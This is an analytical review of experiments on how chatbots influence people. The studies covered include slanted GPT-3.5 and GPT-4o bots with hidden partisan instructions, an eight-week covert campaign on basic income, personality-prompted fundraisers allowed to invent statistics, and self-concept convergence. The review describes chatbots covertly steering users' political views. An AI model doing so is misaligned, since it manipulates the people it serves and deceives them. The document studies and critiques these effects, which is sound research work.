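Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how politically slanted chatbots affected 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without mentioning that it might be biased. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The slanted versions had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican", take a specified side on each topic, and avoid words such as "liberal" and "conservative" that would reveal the slant.

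In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic, which conservatives tend to favour, was either covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve, or a foreign policy of acting without waiting for allies. The other, which liberals tend to favour, was either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans illegal trade in wildlife and plants. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and four in five began by asking what the policy or law was.

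Fisher and colleagues analysed the shifts with an ordinal logistic regression, in which each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio. When Democrats discussed a conservative cause with the conservative chatbot, their odds of moving past any given point in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot (coefficient 0.98). Republicans who discussed the same causes with the liberal chatbot had less than half the odds of such a move that they had with the neutral one (−0.79). On the liberal causes, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties (1.44 for Democrats, 1.42 for Republicans). The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on those causes because the neutral one had already made both parties more supportive. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the Lacey Act may appeal to conservatives once they learn that it punishes criminals, so even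 a plain description can frame a law in a way that persuades the other side.

These results partly reflect people forming opinions rather than changing them. Depending on the party and the type of topic, between 53 and 75 per cent of people said they knew nothing about the topic beforehand. The first questionnaire offered the answer "I Don't Know Enough to Say", which counted as zero, and the second did not. A person who went from not knowing to mild agreement therefore counted as having shifted, although they had no earlier opinion.

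The second task, on more familiar matters, had people play the mayor of a city. They divided leftover funds among four areas, discussed the plan with the chatbot and then submitted a final budget. The table shows how each area's share changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's slant opposed the person's party.

| Participants and chatbot | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
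| Democrats, conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the slant, but only four differed significantly from the changes people made with the neutral chatbot: veterans and education among Democrats, and safety and education among Republicans. When the slant matched the person's own party, all eight comparisons were significant.

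The budgets are better evidence of influence than the opinions on obscure laws, but the influence may have been ordinary deference to advice. Hidden instructions told each slanted chatbot which two areas to favour for funding, and 48 per cent of people asked the chatbot for its opinion. Someone who hears an adviser's preference and has no real money at stake may well shift their budget partly towards it.

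Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations to find out how the chatbots expressed their slant. The three chatbots didn't differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition, although the result was close to significant (*p* = 0.07). They clearly differed in their framing, with the conservative chatbot talking more about security and about health and safety than the neutral one did, and the liberal chatbot talking more about fairness and equality. This fits the idea that slanted chatbots influence people through framing, but each chatbot's frame always came with a matching recommendation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the information the chatbots gave may also have been false, and the researchers warned participants about this afterwards.

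About 54 per cent of participants who used a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of participants who did not. Noticing the bias was not randomly assigned, so this is only weak evidence that warning people about it would not help.

### Defence spending and backfire

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether a value frame can change people's views when the facts stay the same. They asked 336 American adults to rate, from 1 to 8, whether the United States should spend less or more on defence. Each then had at least six exchanges with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral, and rated defence spending again.

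The paper describes the frames as pacifist and fiscally conservative, but the instructions it prints tell both persuasive chatbots to use fiscal conservatism. One was told to stress lower deficits, and the other to stress essential spending and the danger of excessive cuts. Both were also explicitly told to convince the user. Because the two chatbots drew opposite conclusions from the same value, a difference between their effects can't show how much the choice of value mattered.

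The average rating rose by 0.18 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for increases. It fell by 0.44 points with the one that argued for cuts and by 0.25 points with the neutral one. Only the change with the chatbot for increases differed significantly from the change with the neutral one (by 0.43 points, *p* = 0.009). More than half of the fall seen with the chatbot for cuts also occurred with the neutral one, and the difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.41).

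Wise and colleagues give more attention to a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position being argued for. They report it in 12 of the 35 conservatives who heard arguments for cuts and in 32 of the 62 liberals who heard arguments for increases. They suggest that backfire is common when a chatbot's frame conflicts with a person's values. Their counts can be compared with those for the neutral chatbot.

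| Participants and chatbot | Rating rose | No change | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, argued for cuts | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Conservatives, neutral | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| Liberals, argued for increases | 23 | 32 | 7 |
| Liberals, neutral | 9 | 50 | 9 |

Among conservatives, 34 per cent moved away from the chatbot's position when it argued for cuts, and 26 per cent moved in the same direction after a neutral conversation, a difference of three people. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference is −13 to +30 percentage points, so it is unclear from this study whether the arguments for cuts pushed any conservatives away from that position.

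The ratings show no sign of backfire among liberals. Wise and colleagues count 32 people as cases of backfire, but those people's ratings stayed the same, and by that standard the neutral chatbot backfired on 50 of 68. Of the 62 liberals who heard arguments for increases, 23 raised their rating and only 7 lowered it, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral chatbot. Some had already chosen the lowest rating and could not go lower. Several restated their position more forcefully afterwards, but even ten minutes of thinking about any subject might have that effect.

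Another problem is that Wise and colleagues lost 178 of their 514 recruits (35 per cent) to connection errors, conversations that were too short and unfinished surveys. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if similar people drop out of each. A conservative annoyed by a chatbot's case for cuts has more reason to leave early than one talking to a neutral chatbot, and if such people do leave, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The study also covered only one issue, and the researchers call it exploratory.

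Other results suggest that backfire is uncommon. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats moved towards the conservative chatbot's views and Republicans towards the liberal one's. In a much larger experiment, a chatbot deliberately argued against people's existing views, and participants also moved towards the chatbot's position.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the studies so far, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to discuss it. In everyday use, people often ask for things like recipes, which give a chatbot little occasion to bring up a topic like defence spending. To study persuasion in something closer to everyday use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to one of three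 groups.

For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. The second and third groups used the service without the instruction. At the end, each group had one conversation with a chatbot inside a survey. The third group's chatbot openly argued against their view of universal basic income, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

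People then rated three statements about basic income, including a proposal for $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument had moved the average rating by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07). One open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). That is close to the average of 0.45 that Velez and colleagues cite for chatbot conversations about conspiracy beliefs. In a ballot on the $1,500 proposal, these shifts would correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is indistinguishable from zero. About 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey, so uneven drop-out is an unlikely explanation.

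The open conversation is a much better test of backfire than the defence study because the chatbot argued against nearly everyone's existing view. Supporters of basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations towards opposing it, and opponents moved 0.22 towards supporting it. People with stronger views may have moved somewhat less, though that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. A few individuals could have become more committed to their original view, but these averages would be unlikely if backfire were as common as Wise and colleagues suggest.

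### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign, partly because the covert arguments seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never came across the topic. Velez and colleagues had picked it because it connects to everyday worries about work and money. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the group, so they added suggested discussion topics and an economics story to everyone's version of the service.

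A simple calculation shows how much of the gap this explains. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on people who met none, the effect on those it reached was about

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

(0.068 in the published analysis). So rarity accounts for a factor of two. Even among the people it reached, the covert campaign had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

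Much of the rest probably comes from how directly the chatbot argued. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, which was about something else, and 212 words in the open conversation, which was entirely about basic income. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments saw more than twice as many of them as people with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

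The timing of the measurements also differed. People answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, but they might have read a covert argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14. Among those with an opening within seven days, it was 0.09. Fading would produce this pattern, but these groups are not random, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

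An earlier trial on the same service, the one with the social media instructions, is an intermediate case. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media and compared the one-sided chatbot with a balanced one. Talking to a chatbot was part of the task, but the chatbot's aim was hidden.

| Experiment | Who chose the topic | How the chatbot argued | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
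| Basic income, eight weeks | the user | one or two sentences, covertly | 0.034 |
| Basic income, estimate for people reached | the user | one or two sentences, covertly | 0.068 |
| Social media, during the trial | the researchers | at length, covertly | 0.17 |
| Basic income, one conversation | the researchers | at length, openly | 0.36 |

Three weeks after the first measurement, the effect on views of social media had fallen to 0.10. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The table allows only a rough comparison, because the topics differ and the researchers had not preregistered this trial. Still, it suggests that a hidden slant can have a moderate effect when people spend time on the subject, and that much of the effect then fades.

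For a covert slant on one policy, a survey experiment can overstate everyday influence by a factor of about ten, though the factor will vary with the setting. Participants in the field experiment earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week, and the home page nudged them towards economics, so the covert effect might be smaller in ordinary use. It might be larger if a company gave a more insistent instruction or trained its model to persuade. But this would be commercially risky, because even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to find the service biased and slightly less willing to keep using it (by about 0.11 standard deviations).

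The choice of participants also matters. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the same kind of one-off conversation about basic income on people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The conversation moved them by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the two models on the service and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 among the voters.

The survey figure is more relevant to people who ask a chatbot about a policy themselves, since they choose the exposure, but few people seem to do this. According to figures from Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before national elections, concerned elections or voting. About 6 per cent touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

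A slant towards a broad value might affect many more conversations than a slant on one policy. A chatbot that consistently favoured achievement over family, for example, could show that preference whenever somebody asked about a job, a move or weekend plans. None of these experiments tested such a slant, and the low exposure to arguments about basic income is weak evidence of how often a broad slant would matter.

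### Who gives way in an argument

A chatbot may also fail to persuade because it stops defending its assigned position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to oppose their views. For one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal details, such as each participant's age, occupation and self-description. A control group read a fixed statement against their views and could search the web.

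On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one, neither significantly different from the 0.75 in the control group. The chatbot also rated its own position after the conversation, which had moved by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the chatbot's position moved, and in 36 mainly because the person's did.

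Chatbots may still be able to persuade people. The human figures are absolute changes, so they count a move away from the chatbot's position the same as a move towards it. If half the participants moved up a point and half moved down, the average change would be 1 even with no persuasion. The control group had also read an argument against their view, so the comparison measures only what a debate adds to reading. And a chatbot that drifts towards neutral halfway through is no longer arguing much of its assigned case.

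Being asked to debate may itself have made people harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's first view. People who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

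Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it could not really hold one. Debates by Jiang and colleagues suggest this belief is wrong in practice, at least for GPT-4o, whose stated position shifted more than its human opponents' did.

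In an older study, students who had first written for or against equality held on to it better after an attack, which fits the idea that arguing back should help people resist. But the effect of the AI label may depend on the subject, and few people have deep convictions about when to exercise. ChatGPT's moral advice was about as influential when people believed it came from an unnamed adviser, and PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a similar result for conspiracy beliefs. The covert remarks about basic income gave people little to argue with but barely changed their views, so a lack of resistance isn't enough for persuasion.

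### Attitudes towards policies and the values behind them

These experiments measured attitudes, budget choices and opinions on single questions. None measured whether people's value priorities changed. Wise and colleagues describe theirs as a study of "value-driven" decisions, but they inferred values from whether participants called themselves liberal or conservative.

As with the moral verdicts, new beliefs about the facts could explain some of the shifts. After the chatbot argued for more spending, one liberal in the defence study raised their rating from 3 to 6 and explained that a well-funded military can create jobs and drive innovation.

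Wise and colleagues also labelled the values, such as security or efficiency, that people mentioned when explaining their ratings, and compared the explanations from before and after the conversation. Some people mentioned a new value afterwards, but they may just have been adopting the chatbot's language.

Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, which provides one test of whether the chatbots changed how much people cared about security in general. If they had, views on crime prevention and national security should have shifted along with views on defence. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these other areas. With only about 110 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that the chatbots changed views only on the policy under discussion.

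To infer a change in values, researchers would have to find effects well beyond that policy. Suppose a chatbot argues for defence spending on the ground that it keeps society stable. If this makes a person value stability more, their rating of societal security on the PVQ-RR should rise relative to a control group, while their ratings of opposing values, such as stimulation, should tend to fall. Their views on immigration might also shift, even if the chatbot never mentioned it. Separate factual questions, such as whether defence spending creates jobs, would help to show how much of the change came from new beliefs. The pattern would also have to persist for weeks. Velez and colleagues followed the same people for about three months, long enough to run such a test, but their surveys asked about policies and AI.

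## Chatbots with a personality and people's view of themselves

Even a chatbot that doesn't argue for a side, as the partisan chatbots did, might change how people see themselves. Someone who spends ten minutes with a cheerful, patient chatbot might come away thinking of themselves as slightly more cheerful and patient. To test for this change in self-concept, researchers need to measure both the chatbot's personality and how users see their own.

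### Giving a chatbot a personality and scoring it

A chatbot's default manner comes from its training, but written instructions can change it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play a charity fundraiser called Alex in eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The instructions covered both content and grammar. The pessimistic versions never mentioned hope. The authoritative versions said "we" and made statements, while the submissive ones said "I", spoke apologetically and asked questions.

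Researchers usually score a model's personality by having it fill in a questionnaire written for people. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate itself on twelve good traits, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight bad ones, such as jealous and stingy. They repeated this 100 times, shuffling the order of the traits, and averaged the answers. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely), the model gave itself 0.87 for trustworthy, 0.80 for enthusiastic and 0.09 for jealous. The answers were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between runs.

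Consistent answers can still be poor evidence of how a model behaves. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) argues that models are unsuited to self-report because they have no subjective experience to report on. It instead asks them how similar they are to a person with a given trait, much as the PVQ-RR asks people to compare themselves with portraits of others. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of themselves differ from their behaviour. For example, a model that rates itself low on "nosy" may still ask many personal questions.

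Li and colleagues therefore checked whether users saw the same personality. After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on the same 20 traits, and their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the model's ratings of itself. This correlation mostly reflects the difference between good and bad traits. Even without talking to it, most people would guess that a polite assistant is more sincere than whiny. Participants' average ratings of themselves, made before the conversation, already correlate with the model's ratings of itself at about 0.92 when calculated from the published averages.

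The eight versions of Alex provide a better test, because different users met different personalities. Genç and colleagues asked 193 people to identify Alex's personality after talking with it for three minutes. They recognized optimism or pessimism 89 per cent of the time and the style of reasoning 74 per cent of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59 per cent of the time. When Alex was both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter noticed the submissiveness.

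### Measuring the distance between two personalities

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 92 American adults rated themselves on the 20 traits, talked with GPT-4o by text, and rated themselves again. The researchers instructed the chatbot only to converse in short, natural sentences on the user's topic, so it kept its default personality. Half the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as their most treasured memory or what they would do if money were no object. The other half discussed topics like gardening tips or why cats are popular on the internet. Conversations averaged nine minutes and 21 turns.

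The researchers measured how far a person's self-ratings were from the chatbot's with the Manhattan distance, named after the way one walks round city blocks instead of cutting across them. It is the sum of the gaps on the separate traits:

D = |person₁ − chatbot₁| + |person₂ − chatbot₂| + … + |person₂₀ − chatbot₂₀|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, whichever rating is higher. With 20 traits rated from 0 to 1, the distance can range from 0 to 20. The example below compares three of the chatbot's actual scores, rounded, with those of an invented person.

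| Trait | Chatbot | Person before | Person after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Organized | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Jealous | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The degree of alignment is the distance before minus the distance after, here 0.63 − 0.53 = 0.10. The person counts as having moved towards the chatbot even though they moved away from it on "organized".

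The average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83 among people who discussed personal topics (*p* < 0.001, *d* = 0.22). It fell from 4.55 to 4.38 among those who discussed impersonal topics, but this change was not significant. Alignment also correlated with the number of turns (*r* = 0.245). But people could stop at any point after five minutes and ten turns, so those who kept talking may have already differed from the rest.

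The shift was small. A fall of 0.36 over 20 traits is about 0.018 per trait, or just under two points on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants' ratings changed by nearly eight points per trait between the two questionnaires, counting movement in either direction. Most of that movement did not bring them closer to the chatbot.

Self-ratings in the personal group also became more alike. The average distance between two participants fell from 5.32 to 5.07, and Li and colleagues warn that if millions of people talk with the same chatbot, their self-concepts could become more uniform. The published test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the 1,035 possible pairs as independent observations, although each of the 46 participants appears in 45 of them. The researchers also did not compare the fall with any change in the impersonal group.

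### Convergence without a conversation

Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (Welker, Wheatley and colleagues, 2024), in which people in groups of four talked in pairs. After a conversation, partners described themselves more similarly than before, an effect the researchers called inter-self alignment. Partners whose self-views aligned more also enjoyed the conversation more, and this depended on both partners changing their self-views.

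The original study had no group that skipped the conversation. Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) tested such a group online in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*. Participants rated themselves on 60 traits, did about ten minutes of arithmetic, and rated themselves again, with instructions not to talk to anyone. The self-ratings of people who had never met still converged. So did another group's ratings of how good or bad the traits were, which no conversation partner could have influenced.

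Izuma and Kakinuma attribute this to a drop in noise. People answer somewhat haphazardly the first time they see a list of traits and more consistently the second time. This drop can also shrink the distance between a person's ratings and a chatbot's. Suppose a person's settled view of their own confidence is 0.73, the same as the chatbot's score. If their first rating misses that view by 0.10 and their second by 0.05, the distance falls by 0.05, although they see themselves as they did before. Regression to the mean is different because it can occur even when the second answers are as noisy as the first.

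Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, accepted that repetition causes some convergence. They recruited 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of the people who had talked. The difference was *d* = 0.54 over all the conversations and 0.28 after the first one. This is reasonable evidence that conversation adds to the convergence, although the researchers recruited the control group later and did not assign people to the groups at random.

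The experiment with GPT-4o assigned people at random, and both groups answered twice. Li and colleagues argue that a drop in noise cannot explain their result, because alignment was significant only for personal topics. But the group that discussed impersonal topics also moved 0.16 towards the chatbot. The reported *p* of 0.279 for that change is corrected for multiple comparisons, and the uncorrected value would be about 0.05. Repetition may well account for a shift of that size in both groups.

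A direct test of whether the personal group moved further gave *p* = 0.026. The difference between the groups, 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, is therefore the better estimate of what personal topics added. It amounts to one point per trait on the 100-point slider. The chatbot's personality may not have caused this difference, because the personal topics included an accomplishment that makes the participant proud and what they are most grateful for. Writing about these topics in a diary might improve someone's self-image just as much.

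### Towards the chatbot or towards a better self

GPT-4o rated itself high on the good traits and low on the bad ones, so for most participants, seeing themselves more favourably would also bring them closer to the chatbot. On average, participants rated themselves lower on all eight bad traits after the conversation than before it, but still higher than the chatbot rated itself.

The two explanations predict different changes when people already rate themselves more favourably than the chatbot does. Alignment should lower their ratings, while a general improvement in self-image should raise them further. Participants' average started above the chatbot's on four good traits (generous, organized, affectionate and loyal). Two of these averages rose slightly and two fell, none by more than 0.02.

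Li and colleagues' averages for each trait allow a stronger check. A perfectly flattering set of scores would have 1 on every good trait and 0 on every bad one. Over the conversation, participants' ratings moved 0.44 closer to these perfect scores but only 0.25 closer to the chatbot's. If the ratings had only been moving towards the chatbot's, the first number could not exceed the second, because any rating that started out more favourable than the chatbot's would have moved away from the perfect score. So, on balance, ratings that were already more favourable than the chatbot's became even more favourable. The invented person in the table shows the same pattern, moving 0.20 closer to the perfect scores and 0.10 closer to the chatbot's.

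This calculation combines both topic groups and comes without a margin of error, since the published averages don't include one. Some of the shift may be real movement towards the chatbot, but participants' average shift looks more like an improvement in self-image than imitation of GPT-4o.

An improved self-image would also explain why people whose ratings moved closer to the chatbot's enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues propose that alignment helps people perceive the chatbot accurately, which makes them feel that they and the chatbot see things the same way, and so they enjoy the conversation. Enjoyment could also cause the alignment. A pleasant conversation puts people in a good mood, which may lead them to rate themselves more favourably, and here that means more like GPT-4o.

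An experiment with two opposed personalities could show whether people take on a chatbot's traits. One chatbot would be outgoing and spontaneous, the other reserved and methodical, and both would be equally pleasant. Participants would be randomly assigned to discuss the same personal topics with one of them. If people take on the chatbot's traits, those who talked to the outgoing one should end up rating themselves as more outgoing and less organized than the other group. If talking about oneself merely improves self-image, both ratings should rise equally in both groups. A drop in noise in the ratings would also affect both groups equally.

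The personalities would have to be equally pleasant because a gloomy chatbot can lower its user's mood. The user might then describe themselves as less cheerful, which would look like alignment with the chatbot's personality. The experiment with Alex indicates that this is a risk.

### Eight fundraisers and ten euros

After testing whether people could identify Alex's personality, Genç and colleagues randomly assigned 360 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom to one of the eight versions. Alex spent three minutes asking each person to support an invented wildlife charity and was allowed to make up realistic statistics and stories. Each person then received a virtual €10 and decided how much of it to donate.

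Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (*p* = 0.07). The researchers had predicted that optimism would raise more money, but people gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions. This difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05) and accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in donations. Authority and reasoning style made no detectable difference. Because three aspects of personality were tested separately, one borderline result in the unexpected direction is only weak evidence of an effect.

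Alex's personality had clearer effects on people's mood and their opinion of Alex. People who talked with a pessimistic version rated their own mood 1.85 points lower than those who talked with an optimistic one. They also rated Alex 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent. People rated the rational versions 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones.

Genç and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's personality affects donations indirectly, through perceptions and emotions. People who trusted Alex more did give more, by €0.97 for each point of trust, and each point of perceived competence went with another €0.92. If these perceptions caused the donations, the pessimistic versions should have lost about

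0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55

per person through lower trust and competence. They raised slightly more instead. The researchers suggest that people may have donated to relieve the bad mood that Alex had put them in, but they did not test this. People also rated Alex only after deciding on a donation, so some who had just given generously may have reported more trust because it justified their decision.

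The donation is a choice, so it could express a value such as concern for nature. But the money was not the participants' own, and someone who cares deeply about wildlife might refuse to support an unfamiliar charity. The results show that Alex's manner had little effect on what people gave. They can't show whether talking to Alex made people more generous, because the study did not include a chatbot with no assigned personality.

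### Self-descriptions, traits and values

A personality trait is a pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves over time. A self-description gives the person's belief about that pattern, and the belief can change in nine minutes without the pattern changing. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the average self-rating for "stingy" fell from 0.35 to 0.29, but nobody checked whether participants then tipped more or lent things more readily. To detect a changed trait, researchers would need records of behaviour over weeks, or ratings from friends who did not know which chatbot the person had talked with. Li and colleagues measured self-concept only once after the conversation and describe the shifts as short-term.

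Even a change in someone's traits would not be a change in their values. A disorganized person may care a great deal about order, perhaps because disorder keeps causing them trouble. Similarly, a person who comes to see themselves as less selfish does not necessarily give other people's interests more weight than before, and may even feel that they already do enough for others.

A better self-image could be mistaken for a change in values on the PVQ-RR, because someone who feels more generous may rate a portrait of a caring person as more like themselves. An experimenter could test for this by adding questions that don't involve comparing oneself with a portrait, such as whether a better-paid job or time with a sick parent matters more. If only the portrait ratings changed, a better self-image would be the more likely explanation.

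## Chatbots told to stay neutral

Several of the experiments covered so far, such as the one on defence spending, used a neutral chatbot only as a comparison. Rahman and colleagues instead tested whether people's value priorities change when a chatbot helps them think through a decision without recommending anything.

### Three dilemmas and a thinking partner

Two hundred American adults, recruited through Prolific, did three rounds of the same task in about half an hour. In each round they read a real dilemma from the discussion site Reddit, wrote the person at least 30 words of advice, and filled in part of the PVQ-RR. One dilemma was the job offer in another city. Another concerned an 18-year-old man with a sports scholarship who hopes to become a personal trainer, but whose stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. The third concerned a 23-year-old who pays half the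 household's rent and does most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but has signed a lease two hours away. In each dilemma, someone's own interests conflict with their ties to other people. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each), labeled on screen only as an "AI assistant" and "thinking partner". Everyone opened with the same ready-made message asking for the main things to weigh, then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The chatbots had hidden instructions to help the person reason, never to recommend anything and never to argue for a value. The instructions named no values. Rahman and colleagues checked the length and similarity of the replies, but they report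 no check of whether the chatbots followed their instructions.

The 50 people in the control group read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen and could not reply. The researchers had assembled the text from the three models' summaries of the dilemma. In the third round, nobody had help from AI. Participants knew the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, but not that it measured changes in their values.

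### From portraits to a single score

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the instruction from the PVQ-RR's 40-item predecessor: "think about how much each person is or is not like you". Respondents rate each person from 1 (not like them at all) to 6 (very much like them).

Participants rated portraits three times in half an hour. To keep them from repeating earlier answers from memory, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 portraits into three forms of 19, with one portrait for each of Schwartz's nineteen values, and gave each person a different form in each round. One portrait is too little to measure a narrow value, so they scored only the four higher-order groups. On each form, openness to change (OC) is the average of four ratings, self-enhancement (SE) of three, and conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST) of five each. The two remaining portraits,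 for face and humility, are not scored because those values lie on the borders between groups.

To check that the forms were interchangeable, the researchers had another 100 people complete all 57 portraits. Scores on a single form correlated with scores on the full questionnaire at between 0.88 and 0.97, but these correlations are inflated because each form is a third of the full questionnaire. The average correlation between forms, 0.79, is a better guide. Average scores for openness and self-enhancement also differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect the experiment found. These differences do not undermine the comparison between groups, because every group received the forms in the same proportions and the analysis adjusted for form.

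People also use rating scales differently. Someone who gives every portrait a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every portrait a 3. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all the portraits from each of their scores. A centred score of 0.5 for conservation means the person rates it half a point above their own average.

The main outcome combines the four scores into one axis, with personal focus at the positive end and social focus at the negative end:

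axis = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

The weights are the numbers of portraits, so the first term is the average of seven personal ratings and the second is the average of ten social ratings. A score of zero means equal weight on both.

The table gives invented averages for a group in which only self-enhancement changes, from 3.5 to 4.1. Face and humility stay at 4.0.

| | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after |
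|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.5 | 4.1 | −0.79 | −0.28 |
| Conservation | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.29 | −0.38 |
| Self-transcendence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 19 ratings | 4.29 | 4.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Axis | −0.43 | −0.17 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Before the change, the axis is (4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3.5) / 7 − (5 × 4.0 + 5 × 5.0) / 10 = 4.07 − 4.50 = −0.43. Afterwards the first term is 4.33, so the axis is −0.17.

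Centring subtracts the average rating from both the personal and social terms, so it doesn't change the axis, which is the difference between them. It does change the separate scores. Self-transcendence falls from 0.71 to 0.62 in the centred columns, although the group rated concern for others at exactly 5.0 both times. Self-enhancement rose, which raised the average rating and made every other score look lower by comparison. A reader who saw only the centred scores might conclude that the group had come to care less about others.

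The effect of a conversation is the change in a chatbot group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (chatbot group in round 2 − chatbot group in round 1) − (control group in round 2 − control group in round 1)

The same formula with round 3 in place of round 2 shows whether an effect lasted into the next task.

### A shift towards personal focus

All four groups started on the social side of the axis, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups were on the personal side. The effects and *d* in the table are the published figures, which adjust for form, dilemma and order. The changes since round 1 are approximate, unadjusted values calculated from other published figures, so the differences between them don't exactly match the published effects.

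| Group | Change by round 2 | Effect relative to control | *d* | Change by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 | +0.32 |
| Claude | +0.52 | 0.38 | 0.46 | +0.32 |
| Gemini | +0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Control (fixed text) | +0.12 | | | +0.23 |

All three effects were significant after a correction for three comparisons. The estimates are not very precise, with rough 95 per cent intervals of 0.17 to 0.69 for ChatGPT and 0.05 to 0.57 for Gemini. All three also depend on the same control group of 50 people, so they are not independent replications. If that group happened to score low in the second round, every chatbot would look more influential than it was. But the chatbot groups' own scores rose and then fell significantly by the third round, which the control group's scores can't easily explain.

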